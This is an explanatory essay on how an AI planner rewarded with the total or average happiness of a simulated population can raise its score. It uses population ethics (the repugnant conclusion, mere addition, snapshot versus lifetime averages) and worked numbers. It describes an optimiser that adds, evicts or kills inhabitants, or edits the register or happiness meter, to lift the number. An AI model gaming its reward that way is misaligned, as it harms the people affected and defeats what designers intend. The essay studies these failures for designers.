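# What an AI does when its score is the total or average happiness of a simulated population

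## Population scores and the ways an AI can raise them

A population score is a single number calculated from the welfare of everyone in a simulated society. Designers need one when they want an AI to run a simulated town or economy well and the simulation has no rule for winning. The two simplest scores are the total and the average of everyone's happiness. Both come from utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best action is the one that produces the most welfare. The choice between them makes no difference while the number of inhabitants stays the same, but it matters a great deal once the AI can affect births, deaths, arrivals and departures, because the AI can then raise the score by changing who lives in the society, without making anyone's life better.

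### Rewards, discounting and the missing goal

Many of the AI systems in question learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts its behaviour towards those that bring more reward. The reward function is the rule that gives the program a number after each step. For chess the natural rule is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Training aims at the accumulated reward, which researchers call the return:

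G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards more. The rewards in a chess game have a finite sum because the game ends, but a simulated town may run forever. Without discounting, a reward of 1 per step would then add up to infinity under good and bad policies alike. With discounting, it adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

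The discount factor affects whether an AI should grow the population, since growth tends to lower the score at first and raise it later. Suppose a new inhabitant will add 4 points to the score at every step from now on, and building them a house will lower it by 10 points once. At γ = 0.9 the newcomer is worth 40 points, so the AI should build the house, but at γ = 0.5 the newcomer is worth only 8, so it should not. The same holds for an untrained planner (a single optimiser that sets policy for a whole society) that calculates the best plan.

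A simulated town has rules for how fast the wheat grows and how many people fit into a house, but unlike chess, it has no rule for what counts as winning. Someone has to choose the goal in such an open-ended simulation, and the AI will pursue it as written. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Captured pieces are then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about. The happiness of the inhabitants is an attractive goal for a town partly because it seems to be what the designer cares about, rather than a proxy for it.

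### The two scores and the zero level

A person's welfare level, as the philosopher Greaves, in *Population axiology* (2017), defines it, is an index of how good or bad a state of affairs is for that person. In a simulation it is whatever the designer's formula returns for an inhabitant, given food, housing, health and so on. Write w₁, w₂, …, w_N for the welfare of N inhabitants. Then

summed score: S = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N

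averaged score: A = S / N

Both formulas assume that a point of welfare means the same for every inhabitant. The summed score also needs a zero level, the welfare at which a life neither adds to the sum nor subtracts from it. Greaves notes that philosophers generally set this level at the threshold where life becomes worth living, but a programmer may well set it at the happiness variable's starting value.

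For example, a population might have four inhabitants with welfare 9, 8, 7 and 2. The planner can leave them alone, add a fifth inhabitant whose welfare will be 4, or remove the one at 2. In this example, neither change affects anybody else.

| Outcome | Welfare levels | Summed score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 9, 8, 7, 2 | 26 | 6.5 |
| Add one at 4 | 9, 8, 7, 2, 4 | 30 | 6 |
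| Remove the one at 2 | 9, 8, 7 | 24 | 8 |

The summed score ranks adding first and removing last, and the averaged score ranks the three outcomes in exactly the opposite order. (The 8 is a snapshot average, taken over those alive at one moment. An average over everyone who ever lived would keep the removed inhabitant in the count.)

If the zero level moves up by 5, the same four lives score 4, 3, 2 and −3, which sum to 6. Adding the fifth inhabitant, who now scores −1, lowers the sum to 5, while removing the unhappiest of the original four instead raises it to 9. Nobody's life has changed, but both effects on the sum have reversed and now match the effects on the average. The average drops by 5 in every row, so the rows keep their ranking. The choice of zero level therefore matters to a designer who sums but not to one who averages.

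A newcomer with welfare w who affects nobody else raises the sum if w is above zero, and raises the average if w is above the current average. Removing someone has the reverse effect. The scores therefore disagree about anyone whose welfare is between zero and the average, and every unequal society in which everyone's welfare is above zero includes such a person. If newcomers crowd the others and lower their total welfare by L, the sum rises only when w is greater than L, and the average rises only when w − L is greater than the old average. In the example, a newcomer at 4 who lowers the welfare of each of the other four by half a point still raises the sum from 26 to 28, though all four are worse off.

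### Why a fixed population hides the difference

If the population size N never changes, the total score is the average score multiplied by a constant. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how outcomes rank or which policy is best, so a designer who tests both scores on a fixed population will find the same best policy and learn nothing about what happens once births are allowed. Greaves points out that someone who accepts utilitarianism for populations of fixed size must still choose between the total, the average and any compromise that reduces to them when the size is fixed. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) illustrates the difference with four people at an average of 50 and sixteen people at an average of 25. The second population has twice the total of the first and half its average.

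This choice doesn't arise in most work on reinforcement learning with several agents, because the number of agents is held constant. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines utilitarian welfare as the sum of the agents' utilities and egalitarian welfare as the utility of the worst-off agent, and notes that the two are the same when there is only one agent. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a family of scores in which one parameter sets how much weight the worst-off get. The ordinary average is at one end (6.5 for the four inhabitants), the minimum is at the other (2), and the geometric mean is in between (about 5.6). These scores are useful for choosing how to share things among a number of people that is given in advance.

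In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026) let learning agents create further agents, so they had to choose between two reward rules that resemble the sum and the average. In one of their environments, predators move about a grid and must pair up to catch prey, and every living predator receives the same reward. Under one rule, each predator gets the full reward for a catch, however many predators there are. If that reward is 10, a team of two gets 20 points in total and a team of eight gets 80 for the same prey. The other rule divides the reward by the number of predators, so the team's total stays at 10. Under both rules, a penalty for creating an agent, a recurring penalty for each living agent and a cap on their number limit growth. The rewards go to individuals acting inside the world, so the experiment does not test a planner, but it shows that the choice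 between sum and average arises as soon as agents can create other agents. Sharma and colleagues also warn that agents who create too many others can exhaust a fixed stock of resources.

### Five ways to raise a score

A planner with full control over the four inhabitants has five ways of pushing the number up.

1. It can improve lives. If the inhabitant at 2 rises to 4, the sum goes to 28 and the average to 7.
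2. It can redistribute. Moving welfare point for point changes neither score: 6, 8, 7 and 5 still add up to 26. Moving goods can help, if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. Food that costs the happiest inhabitant 1 point and brings the unhappiest 3 gives 8, 8, 7 and 5, again a sum of 28 and an average of 7.
3. It can add inhabitants, through births, immigration or copying. For the sum, anyone above zero will do.
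4. It can remove inhabitants, by death, eviction or neglect. For the average, anyone below it will do.
5. It can change who is counted or what the meter reads. If it strikes the inhabitant at 2 off the register, the average reads 8, just as if that person had gone, while the person lives on at 2. If it adds a point to every reading, the sum reads 30, just as if a fifth inhabitant had arrived.

Only the first two routes benefit people who already exist, and redistribution benefits some of them by taking from others. The score doesn't show which route the AI took. An optimiser will take whichever route adds the most points for the resources it uses. That depends on details the programmer may have chosen for other reasons, such as the price of a house, the length of a childhood or whether the dead stay in the database. A summed score therefore need not lead to crowding if houses are expensive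 and medicine is cheap.

Some reward functions count individuals instead of measuring welfare. One scheme in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives a simulated agent +1 for every newborn and −1 for every death, each weighted by how closely the genes of the agent born or lost match its own. Under that rule, improving a life earns nothing unless it leads to a birth or prevents a death. A total-welfare score also comes close to counting individuals when the designer's formula gives every living inhabitant about the same positive welfare.

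### Where the question comes from

Jeremy Bentham set out a procedure for calculating the summed score in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For each person an act affects, the procedure adds up the pleasures it produces and subtracts the pains, then sums these balances across everyone. This fitted his view that a community's interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". The procedure takes the people concerned as given and has no separate step for people the act would bring into existence. Bentham did not expect anyone to carry it out strictly before every decision, but a simulation can do so at every step.

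In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered how large a population utilitarians should want. He assumed that human life on average contains more pleasure than pain. If more people can live at the same average happiness, utilitarians should want as many as possible. If extra people lower the average, utilitarians must weigh the happiness the newcomers gain against the happiness the rest lose. Sidgwick concluded that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. This is generally not the point where the average is greatest, which economists of Malthus's school had tended to treat as the ideal. Sidgwick admitted that his conclusion has an air of absurdity, but he attributed this to its looking much more exact than the rough estimates people actually make. The designer of a simulation can't use that defence, because the simulation stores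 every inhabitant's happiness to several decimal places.

In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Edgeworth framed this as an optimisation problem, seeking the distribution of means and of labour, and the quality and number of the population, that would give the greatest possible happiness. His variables cover the first four ways of raising a score but omit the fifth, because he was trying to maximise happiness rather than a measurement of it.

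Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made population ethics a field of its own. It showed that ranking populations by total happiness can favour an enormous population of lives barely worth living, a result known as the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* credits Sidgwick with coming close to this result.

### Is a reward-maximising AI a utilitarian?

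Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning follows the logic of hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the pleasure and pain it produces. Both the learner and the utilitarian choose an action by estimating the value of what will follow. Both define the good through a signal that is not itself moral, either reward or pleasure, and are instructed to maximise it. Roff concludes that designing a reward is a moral choice, whether or not the designer notices, and that this choice includes deciding whom to count in the population. She also argues that the instruction to maximise makes reward hacking predictable, where a program earns reward in a way that the rules permit but the designer never intended.

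*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) calls the pairing of utilitarianism with reinforcement learning unintuitive, because it sees no learning process in utilitarianism, while reinforcement learning is all about learning. This seems right but irrelevant here, since it concerns how an agent arrives at its policy, not what the policy maximises. A more serious difference is that a utilitarian counts everybody's pleasure, while a learning program maximises only its own reward. A chess program, for example, maximises nobody's welfare. Roff grants part of this, noting that the learner has no moral sentiments and need not be social. With a population score, however, the designer removes the difference by making the program's reward the total or average welfare of the inhabitants, so what philosophers have proved about totals and averages applies to it directly.

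Eckersley (2019) makes the same connection in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, using economics. An objective that ranks outcomes for a population is what economists call a social welfare function, a rule that orders states of society from worse to better, so the known objections to such rules apply to it. Eckersley argues that an AI that learns its goal from human judgements faces the same problems if that goal still ranks every outcome against every other.

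Proofs of this kind show which population scores highest under given assumptions about resources and welfare, but they do not show that a particular AI will find that population or that a particular simulation allows it. Those questions require looking at cases: economic models that compute a best population size, agent-based models (simulations in which many individuals follow rules and their interactions produce the society's behaviour), city-building games that people have optimised as far as they can, planners trained by reinforcement learning, towns of agents run by language models, and deployed systems that influence who their own users are. The economic models are closest to the theory because they solve for the optimum directly. A trained planner may stop well short of the optimum, so a run without overcrowding is weak evidence that the score was safe.

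## Theory: when a summed score favours a very large population

Whether a planner with a summed score crowds its town depends on how much welfare each person gets from a share of the town's resources. The easiest case to work out is a town with a fixed food supply, where the fields yield 1,000 units a day however many people live there. (Most real towns produce more when more people work in them, and economic models allow for this.) R is the supply, N is the number of people, c is each person's share, and u(c) is the welfare a person gets from that share. Everyone has the same u, more food always makes a person happier, and the planner chooses N.

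### When one more person raises the sum

Suppose that each extra unit of food does a person less good than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns. Moving a little food from a well-fed person to a hungrier one then raises the sum, as Greaves, in *Optimum population size*, points out, so the best division of any supply is an equal one. Each share is R/N, and the summed score is

S = N · u(R/N)

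Now add one person. The newcomer brings welfare of u(c), but also eats c units that the others would have eaten. Each of those units was worth u′(c) points to whoever lost it, where u′(c) is the welfare that one more unit brings to someone who already has c. The sum therefore changes by about

u(c) − c · u′(c)

and it rises with N as long as u(c) exceeds c·u′(c). Differentiating S gives the same expression. The best population is the one at which the two terms are equal.

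Since N is R/c, the sum can also be written as R · u(c)/c, which is the food supply multiplied by the welfare that each unit of food produces. The planner therefore chooses the share c that produces the most welfare per unit of food, and that share doesn't depend on R. If the harvest doubles, the best population doubles and nobody is better off, so a summed score won't make a richer town less crowded.

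### Three welfare functions

The table gives the sum for R = 1,000 under three rules that a programmer might plausibly write.

| People | Share each | Sum if u = ln(c) | Sum if u = √c | Sum if u = c − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 31.6 | 999 |
| 100 | 10 | 230 | 316 | 900 |
| 368 | 2.72 | 368 | 607 | 632 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | −23,026 | 3,162 | −9,000 |

With the natural logarithm, u′(c) is 1/c, so c·u′(c) is always 1. Adding people raises total welfare until ln(c) falls to 1, at a share of about 2.72 units. Total welfare therefore peaks at about 368 people, each with a welfare of 1. The same food could keep 1,000 people at the zero level, about 2.7 times as many.

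When u(c) = √c, a newcomer adds √c of welfare and reduces the others' total by c·u′(c), which is always half as much. Total welfare is √(RN), which keeps rising without limit as the population N grows. A million people would have a thousandth of a unit each and a welfare of about 0.03 each, for a total of about 31,623.

With u = c − 1, a newcomer adds c − 1 points and reduces the others' total by c, so each arrival lowers the sum by 1. The sum is 1,000 − N, and the best population is the smallest the rules allow. Returns don't diminish, so the planner gains nothing by spreading food among more people, and each extra person uses one unit just to reach a score of zero.

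Diminishing returns favour dividing resources into many small shares, but each person needs some resources just to reach the zero level, and these add nothing to the sum. A planner that creates more people uses more resources this way, which favours fewer people with larger shares. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, noticed that people tend to forget this when they reason that food does most good for those who have least, so the greatest sum must come from lives barely worth living.

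If u is the logarithm of c, u is zero at a share of 1 and the best share is 2.72. If u is √c − 1, u is also zero at a share of 1, but the best share is 4 and the best population is 250. Greaves, following the economist Partha Dasgupta, takes this to be typical and thinks the best share is unlikely to be more than a few times the share at which life is just worth living. Whether that is alarming depends on how well people live at three times the share at which u is zero, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

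If returns diminish very steeply, the best share moves even closer to the zero share. Dasgupta, in *Birth and Death*, describes the limit as Sidgwick's "hedonistic zero". The economist Eric Maskin, in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, explains that when anything beyond the first few units hardly improves a life, the planner does better to use those units to support another person. Maskin adds that the people in this optimum lead good lives, but only barely. Their welfare can still be high, however. Take u = 1 − 1/c⁹, which is zero at a share of 1 and can never exceed 1. The best population is about 774. Each person gets only 1.29 units, which is close to the zero share, but their welfare is 0.9, nine tenths of the upper limit. A designer who judged crowding by the size of the houses would disagree about this town with one who judged it by the happiness readings.

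Maskin also doubts two of the usual reasons for assuming diminishing returns. One is that people dislike risk, but a person's attitude to gambles need not measure how well off they are. The other is that society dislikes inequality, but this concerns how to combine different people's welfare, and a plain sum doesn't account for inequality. A programmer who copies a logarithm from an economics textbook may therefore be copying an assumption about attitudes to risk. In a summed score, the curve should describe how much happier food makes people, because the size of the population will depend on the curve's shape.

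### A happiness meter that starts at zero

Many designers would use a meter that runs from 0 to 100. If the meter reads 0 for someone with no food and returns diminish from the first unit, the best population has no limit. Each unit a person eats does less good than the ones before it, so the last unit does less good than the average unit. A newcomer who eats c units adds u(c) to the total, which is c times the good done by the average unit. The others lose c·u′(c), which is c times the good done by the last unit. The loss is always smaller than the gain, so each added person raises the total.

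With the meter u = 100c/(c + 1), a share of c = 1 gives a reading of 50 and a share of c = 9 gives 90. The designer can change which reading counts as zero in the sum, without changing the meter, by subtracting a constant from each person's reading.

| Reading that counts as zero | Best population | Each person's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 414 | 71 |
| 10 | 2,162 | 32 |
| 1 | 9,000 | 10 |
| 0 | no limit | approaches 0 |

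The food and the people's enjoyment of it are the same in every row. Subtracting 50 instead of 1 cuts the best population from 9,000 to 414. (Subtracting 100 would make every life count as negative, and the best town would be empty.)

With nothing subtracted, each added person raises the total by less as the population grows. A population of 9,000 scores 90,000 and one of 99,000 scores 99,000, and the sum can never reach 100,000. Since eleven times the population raises the score by only a tenth, even a modest building cost would eventually stop the growth. With the square root, eleven times the population always more than triples the score.

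Now suppose the meter follows the logarithm, but the programmer has clipped it at 0. The planner again does best by feeding 368 people, but the sum stays at 368 even if a million others live in the town without food, because each of them scores 0. Without the clipping, a single person with a thousandth of a unit of food would lower the sum by almost 7 points. A meter that runs from 0 to 100 also has no negative scores, so hunger and illness can reduce what a person adds to the sum, but that person's own score can't lower it, however miserable they are.

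### The repugnant conclusion

The square-root town is a small case of the repugnant conclusion. As Parfit stated it, for any population of at least ten billion people who all live very well, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. Parfit derives this from total happiness in steps. Population B has twice as many people as population A, and each is more than half as happy as the people in A, so B contains more happiness. C differs from B in the same way, and the series continues to Z, an enormous population whose members never suffer but have nothing to enjoy except "muzak and potatoes".

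Parfit accepted that the world's resources wouldn't allow anyone to produce Z, but he didn't think this was a good defence of the total view. He compared it with the view that only the relief of suffering matters, which implies that the painless destruction of all life would be the best outcome. Saying that we can't bring about that outcome would be a poor defence of that view.

Greaves nevertheless separates this theoretical conclusion from a practical one, which is that for any outcome we could actually bring about, we could bring about a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. The total view implies the practical conclusion only if welfare depends on population size in quite special ways, which Greaves considers unrealistic. That seems right about the Earth, but in a simulation a programmer may be able to introduce such a dependence with one line of code. With 1,000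 units of food, using ln(c) for welfare gives a town of 368, while using √c gives the practical repugnant conclusion.

### Mere addition

Rejecting the total may not avoid this conclusion, because Parfit's mere addition argument reaches a similar one from premises that people who reject the total also tend to accept. The steps are his, with numbers added here.

1. In A, ten people have a welfare of 8.
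2. In A+, the same ten have 8, and ten others on an undiscovered continent have 4. The others' lives are well worth living and harm nobody, so it is hard to believe that A+ is worse than A.
3. In Divided B, both groups have 7. Ten people have lost 1 point each and ten have gained 3. The gains exceed the losses and go to those who were worse off, so Divided B is better than A+.
4. In B, somebody crosses the ocean and the two groups become one population of twenty. Nothing else has changed, so B is as good as Divided B.

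B is therefore better than A+, which is not worse than A, so B can't be worse than A. But Parfit reports that most people who compare A and B directly think B is worse. Repeating the steps leads towards Z. The summed scores of the four populations are 80, 120, 140 and 140, so the sum never falls. The averaged scores are 8, 6, 7 and 7, so on that measure the first step makes things worse.

One objection is that the original ten end up worse off, so the extra people did harm them after all. Parfit replies by supposing that A+ was the actual world and A was only a possibility. He then asks whether it would have been better if the worse-off group had never existed, and whether a later change from A+ to B would have been an improvement. Most people find it hard to say yes to the first question or no to the second.

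Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues for the larger population in two steps, the first of which benefits everyone who already exists. The first world has a million people, each with a welfare of 100. In the second world, the same million have 101, and 99 million more people have 1. In the third, all 100 million have 3. The move to the second world improves every existing life and adds only lives worth living. The move to the third makes welfare more equal and raises both the total and the average. Anyone who denies that the third world is better than the first must deny either that each move is an improvement or that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, write more generally that formal proofs have shown that no theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without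 rejecting some highly plausible principle.

Huemer's three worlds have summed scores of 100, 200 and 300 million. A planner that makes only small changes, and keeps each one that raises its score, could therefore move through such a series without its score ever falling. A designer who reviews the changes one at a time may find nothing to object to until the town is full.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mere addition argument depends on the assumption that we can always compare two populations. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) denies that such comparisons are precise. Two populations may be only roughly equal in value, just as a career as a doctor may be neither better nor worse than one as a writer. Each population in a long series can then be no worse than the one before it, even though the last is much worse than the first. Parfit adds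 that some lives are so good that no number of drab ones could match them, even though each additional drab life has some value and this value never diminishes. He points out that real numbers can't represent this view, because if every drab life adds the same positive amount, enough of them will exceed any number. A planner's reward is a real number, so a designer who has to put the value of a whole town into a single figure can't use Parfit's solution.

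### The utility monster

A summed score can also favour a single being over a large population. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a utility monster, a being that gains more happiness from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. To maximise the sum, we should give it everything we have.

The rate u(c)/c, or points per unit of food, covers both cases. Suppose that one possible inhabitant, a utility monster, gets 10 points from every unit of food, however much it has eaten. People whose welfare is ln(c) produce at most 0.37 points per unit, so a planner free to choose who lives in the town would give all 1,000 units to the monster and score 10,000 instead of 368. People whose welfare is √c can outscore the monster if more than 100,000 of them share the food equally, because each then gets less than a hundredth of a unit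 and produces more than 10 points per unit. Parfit calls Z another utility monster, one whose enormous sum comes from the number of lives instead of the quality of one.

Parfit thought Nozick's utility monster was a bad objection, because the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours, and nobody can imagine such a life. We can imagine a great many lives of muzak and potatoes. This is a fair point about testing a moral principle by intuition, but a program can produce a utility monster even if nobody can imagine its life. This can happen if the happiness variable has no upper limit and one inhabitant's multiplier is too large. A meter from 0 to 100 prevents this, since no single inhabitant can add more than 100 points, but a very large population with low scores can still have the highest total.

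### Is the conclusion really so bad?

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion and argue that it seems repugnant because we are bad at imagining lives with welfare near zero. Huemer argues that we can't reliably tell a life at −1 from a life at 2, since any realistic life mixes many kinds of good and bad. Parfit's example of a life of muzak and potatoes may suggest lifelong boredom, which would itself be bad. Huemer mentions that Ryberg and Tännsjö suggest that even privileged people in prosperous countries typically have lives only barely worth living. If so, life in the very large population might be much like life in those countries today. According to Maskin, Dasgupta replied to Parfit that once we have fixed the zero point, we should admit that any life above it is good. Maskin finds the logic unassailable but adds that a parent wants a child's life to be really good, which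 would be a reason to set a threshold above zero.

Parfit tried to address the worry about hidden misery by changing the example. People like us in bare surroundings might do fairly well by composing long poems, or might find life unbearable, so he imagined much simpler beings with slight pleasures, like those of cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun. He still found it repugnant to conclude that a large enough number of these beings would be better than many people living the best human lives. The new example removes the hidden misery but raises a separate question about the value of simple minds.

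This defence works only if the designer has chosen the zero with some care, which can be checked in a simulated town by looking at how an inhabitant whose welfare is just above zero lives. If they have a dry house, enough to eat and a few friends, then a town full of such people is a decent place and the defenders are right about it. If they are hungry and sick, the town is as bad as it looks, and the designer has set the zero too low.

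Another defence is that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. Huemer, drawing on the philosopher John Broome, argues that we imagine all very large numbers in much the same way, so we don't feel the difference between a million lives and a billion. We are also bad at compounding small amounts. Most people guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be less than a hundred feet thick after fifty folds, but the answer is about 18 million miles. Parfit replied that we needn't picture a large number to understand the belief that no number of drab lives would be enough. Mogensen (2022) reviews the psychological evidence for distrusting these intuitions, including people's weak response to growing numbers of victims, and finds the case for distrust unconvincing.

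The readings in the town of 9,000 people at 10 add up to about three times those in the town of 414 at 71. Most people have seen places of both sizes, so someone who still prefers the smaller town can't be doing so because they are unable to imagine billions. They may be making another mistake Huemer describes, which is to ask which town they would rather live in. That question ignores how many people get to live at all. Smaller quantities can also support Huemer's defense of the repugnant conclusion. Fifty years of ecstasy may seem better than any amount of mild pleasure, but one second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure. Trouble imagining large numbers probably explains some of the resistance to the repugnant conclusion, but not the preference for smaller, happier towns that matters to someone designing one.

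### The joint statement of 2021

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers, economists and others, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agree that the fact that many plausible principles lead to the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They don't endorse the conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy. They cite a late remark in which Parfit called his earlier reasoning a mistake because an implausible conclusion isn't enough to justify rejecting a strong argument.

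The statement is weaker evidence than the number of signatories suggests, because they disagree about why they hold the shared view. Each relies on at least one of several arguments that some of the others reject. Two of these arguments lose much of their force in a simulation. One is that the huge population could never exist, so the total view may give sensible advice in practice. This holds for the town with the logarithm but fails for the town with the square root. The other is that "a life barely worth living" may have no clear meaning outside a particular context. But a program needs a zero point to add up welfare, so its designer has given the phrase a meaning, perhaps without noticing. The statement is about which moral theories deserve to be taken seriously, so someone can agree with all of it and still not want a planner to maximise √c.

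Zuber and colleagues note in the statement that average utilitarianism, the most obvious alternative to summing, can also favour many poor lives over a few excellent ones when there is a large population that nobody can affect. Suppose that a million such people have a welfare of 0. Adding 100 people at 100 raises the average to about 0.01, while adding 20,000 people at 1 raises it to about 0.02. The averaged score therefore ranks the 20,000 poor lives above the 100 excellent ones, as the summed score does.

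## Theory: when an averaged score favours a small or selected population

In that example, the 20,000 poor lives gave the higher average only because a million people whom nobody could affect already kept the average near 0. A planner that controls the whole population can usually get a higher average with fewer inhabitants or different ones.

### Who raises the average

Let N inhabitants have an average welfare of A, so that their total is NA. A newcomer with welfare w who affects nobody else changes the average by

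(NA + w)/(N + 1) − A = (w − A)/(N + 1)

which is positive only if w is above A. Removing someone with welfare w changes it by

(NA − w)/(N − 1) − A = (A − w)/(N − 1)

which is positive only if w is below A. For the four inhabitants at 9, 8, 7 and 2, adding someone at 4 therefore lowers the average by 0.5, and removing the one at 2 raises it by 1.5.

Removing someone has the same effect on the average as making them as happy as the average of everyone else. The other three inhabitants average 8, so evicting the fourth or raising their happiness from 2 to 8 would bring the average to 8. The planner will therefore compare the resources needed to raise the fourth's happiness by 6 points with those needed to evict them, and the programmer may not have made evictions use any resources.

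Each removal also raises the average. Once the inhabitant at 2 has gone, the one at 7 is below the new average of 8, and then the one at 8 is below 8.5. If removals carry no penalty and affect nobody else, the planner ends up with a single inhabitant at 9. If the rules require at least a hundred inhabitants, it keeps the hundred happiest. The same effect can occur without any deaths. For example, an online service's average satisfaction can rise because dissatisfied users leave.

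Removing someone usually affects the others, who may lose a friend or a person whose work they rely on. If they lose L points between them, the removal raises the average only if w + L is below A. The inhabitant at 2 is safe if the other three would lose more than 4.5 points in total. This protects people who matter enough to others, but the planner may still remove someone when doing so harms everyone. If each of the other three loses only half a point, they fall to 8.5, 7.5 and 6.5, and the average still rises from 6.5 to 7.5.

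Parfit (1984) describes a larger case of this kind, Only France Survives, in *Reasons and Persons*. In one possible future every nation flourishes, and the French are the best off for many centuries. In another, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and there is just enough antidote for France. The French then live slightly less well without foreign art, literature and technology. The average is still higher, because billions of people whose lives would have been good, but not as good as those of the French, never exist. Parfit calls it absurd to conclude that this future is better.

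When people share a fixed 1,000 units of food equally, the average is each person's welfare, u(R/N), which falls as N rises. The best population is then the smallest the rules allow. If welfare is ln(c), one inhabitant has 6.9, a hundred have 2.3 each, and 368, the population that maximises the sum, have 1 each. The best population for the average is one whether welfare is ln(c), √c or c − 1, whereas for the sum it depends on the shape of the curve. A bigger harvest makes that one person happier but doesn't increase the best population.

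Two features of a simulation can stop an averaged score from favouring a small population. If happiness is capped at 100 and there is enough food for fifty people to reach 100, a population of one scores no better than a population of fifty. And if people grow food as well as eat it, someone living alone may go hungry, so the population with the highest average happiness may be quite large.

### Snapshot averages and lifetime averages

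Hurka (1982) points out in *Average Utilitarianisms* that there are several ways to average happiness across people and time, and that they lead to different choices. One is to average over the people alive at each moment, then add up those averages. A reinforcement learner whose reward at each step is the current average maximises this sum, apart from discounting. Another is to add up the happiness in each person's whole life, then average over everyone who ever lives.

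In Hurka's example, almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the happiest people today reach 10. One person enjoys only 900. Adding up snapshot averages implies that we should kill this very happy person, because they lower the average at every moment they are alive. The lifetime average doesn't imply this, because the person's life still counts after they die, and killing them takes happy years away from it.

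The same difference appears with the four inhabitants. Suppose that 9, 8, 7 and 2 are also the welfare of their whole lives, and that the fourth has had 1 of the 2 so far. Removing this inhabitant raises the snapshot average from 6.5 to 8. But the lifetime average still includes the shortened life, with a welfare of 1, so it falls from 6.5 to (9 + 8 + 7 + 1)/4, or 6.25.

The objection that averaging recommends killing the unhappy is therefore decisive against snapshot averages, but often fails against lifetime averages. One exception is when the rest of someone's life would be bad on the whole, because an earlier death then raises their lifetime welfare and the average with it. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, finds this intuitive but adds that it doesn't follow that anyone should cause the death. A less comfortable exception is when inhabitants compete for food. Killing the fourth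 inhabitant removes 1 point of lifetime welfare, so it raises the average if their food then gives the others more than 1 point in total.

Small decisions about how to record happiness can also make killing raise the score again. A programmer might divide the happiness in each life by its length, so that long lives don't count for more. Hurka shows that this score favours the immediate death of a person who has enjoyed 1,000 units a year and can now expect only 900, because further years would lower their own average. He also notes that some averages that count only future happiness favour killing people who are below average. A planner that restarts its count with each new plan might use such an average.

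Grill gives another example with two people. One lives to 80 and has a lifetime welfare of 90. The other will either live to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 50 or die at 70 with 48. If each year's score is the average lifetime welfare of the people alive in that year, the yearly scores add up to 5,600 with the longer life and 5,730 with the shorter one. The early death makes the second life worse but raises the total, because that life lowers the average for ten fewer years. Grill avoids the problem by counting each life once, in the year it begins.

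Lifetime averages protect less well against preventing births than against killing, because people who die stay in the average but people who are never born don't enter it. The condition for a newcomer is the same as before, except that A is now the average over everyone who has ever lived. Hurka imagines a history in which lives have contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, until a change in the climate reduces every future life to 90,000. For comparison, the best life today would contain about 1,000. Maximising the lifetime average would still require people to stop having children and let humanity die out, because each child would lower the average slightly. Adding up snapshot averages doesn't have this result, because a happy future adds a large positive number at every moment, while an empty one adds 0.

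### The ancient Egyptians

If the average covers everyone who has ever lived, whether a birth is good depends partly on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Parfit objects, in a passage Grill quotes, that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces the objection to McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory* (1981). Parfit makes the same objection about the distant future. If people many centuries from now will be extremely happy, a child born today is more likely to lower the average, but he argues that this can't be a reason not to have the child.

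If the score is the average lifetime welfare of everyone who has ever lived in a simulated town, the best size for the next generation depends on how many people came before and how well they lived. Suppose a planner will create one last generation, which will share 1,000 units of food equally, and each member's lifetime welfare will be ln(c), where c is their share. With no earlier inhabitants, the best generation has one member. With a hundred earlier inhabitants who each had a lifetime welfare of 0, it has about 116, and with 10,000 of them, about 355. That is close to the 368 that would maximise total welfare, because adding a few hundred people to 10,000 hardly changes the number the total is divided by. But if the hundred earlier inhabitants had a welfare of 7 each, even one newcomer at 6.9 would lower the average, so the planner should create nobody. Recovering a lost database that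 showed their welfare was 7 rather than 0 would therefore change the best size of the next generation from 116 to none.

Grill's solution is to average the lifetime welfare of the people born in each year and add up these averages, so the Egyptians no longer matter to a birth today. Tarsney and colleagues reply that this solves the problem only for the Egyptians themselves. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica would still have to consider how well her contemporaries on the Nile were doing, although she had no way of knowing that they existed. If animals count, a couple today might have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when great numbers of cicadas hatch.

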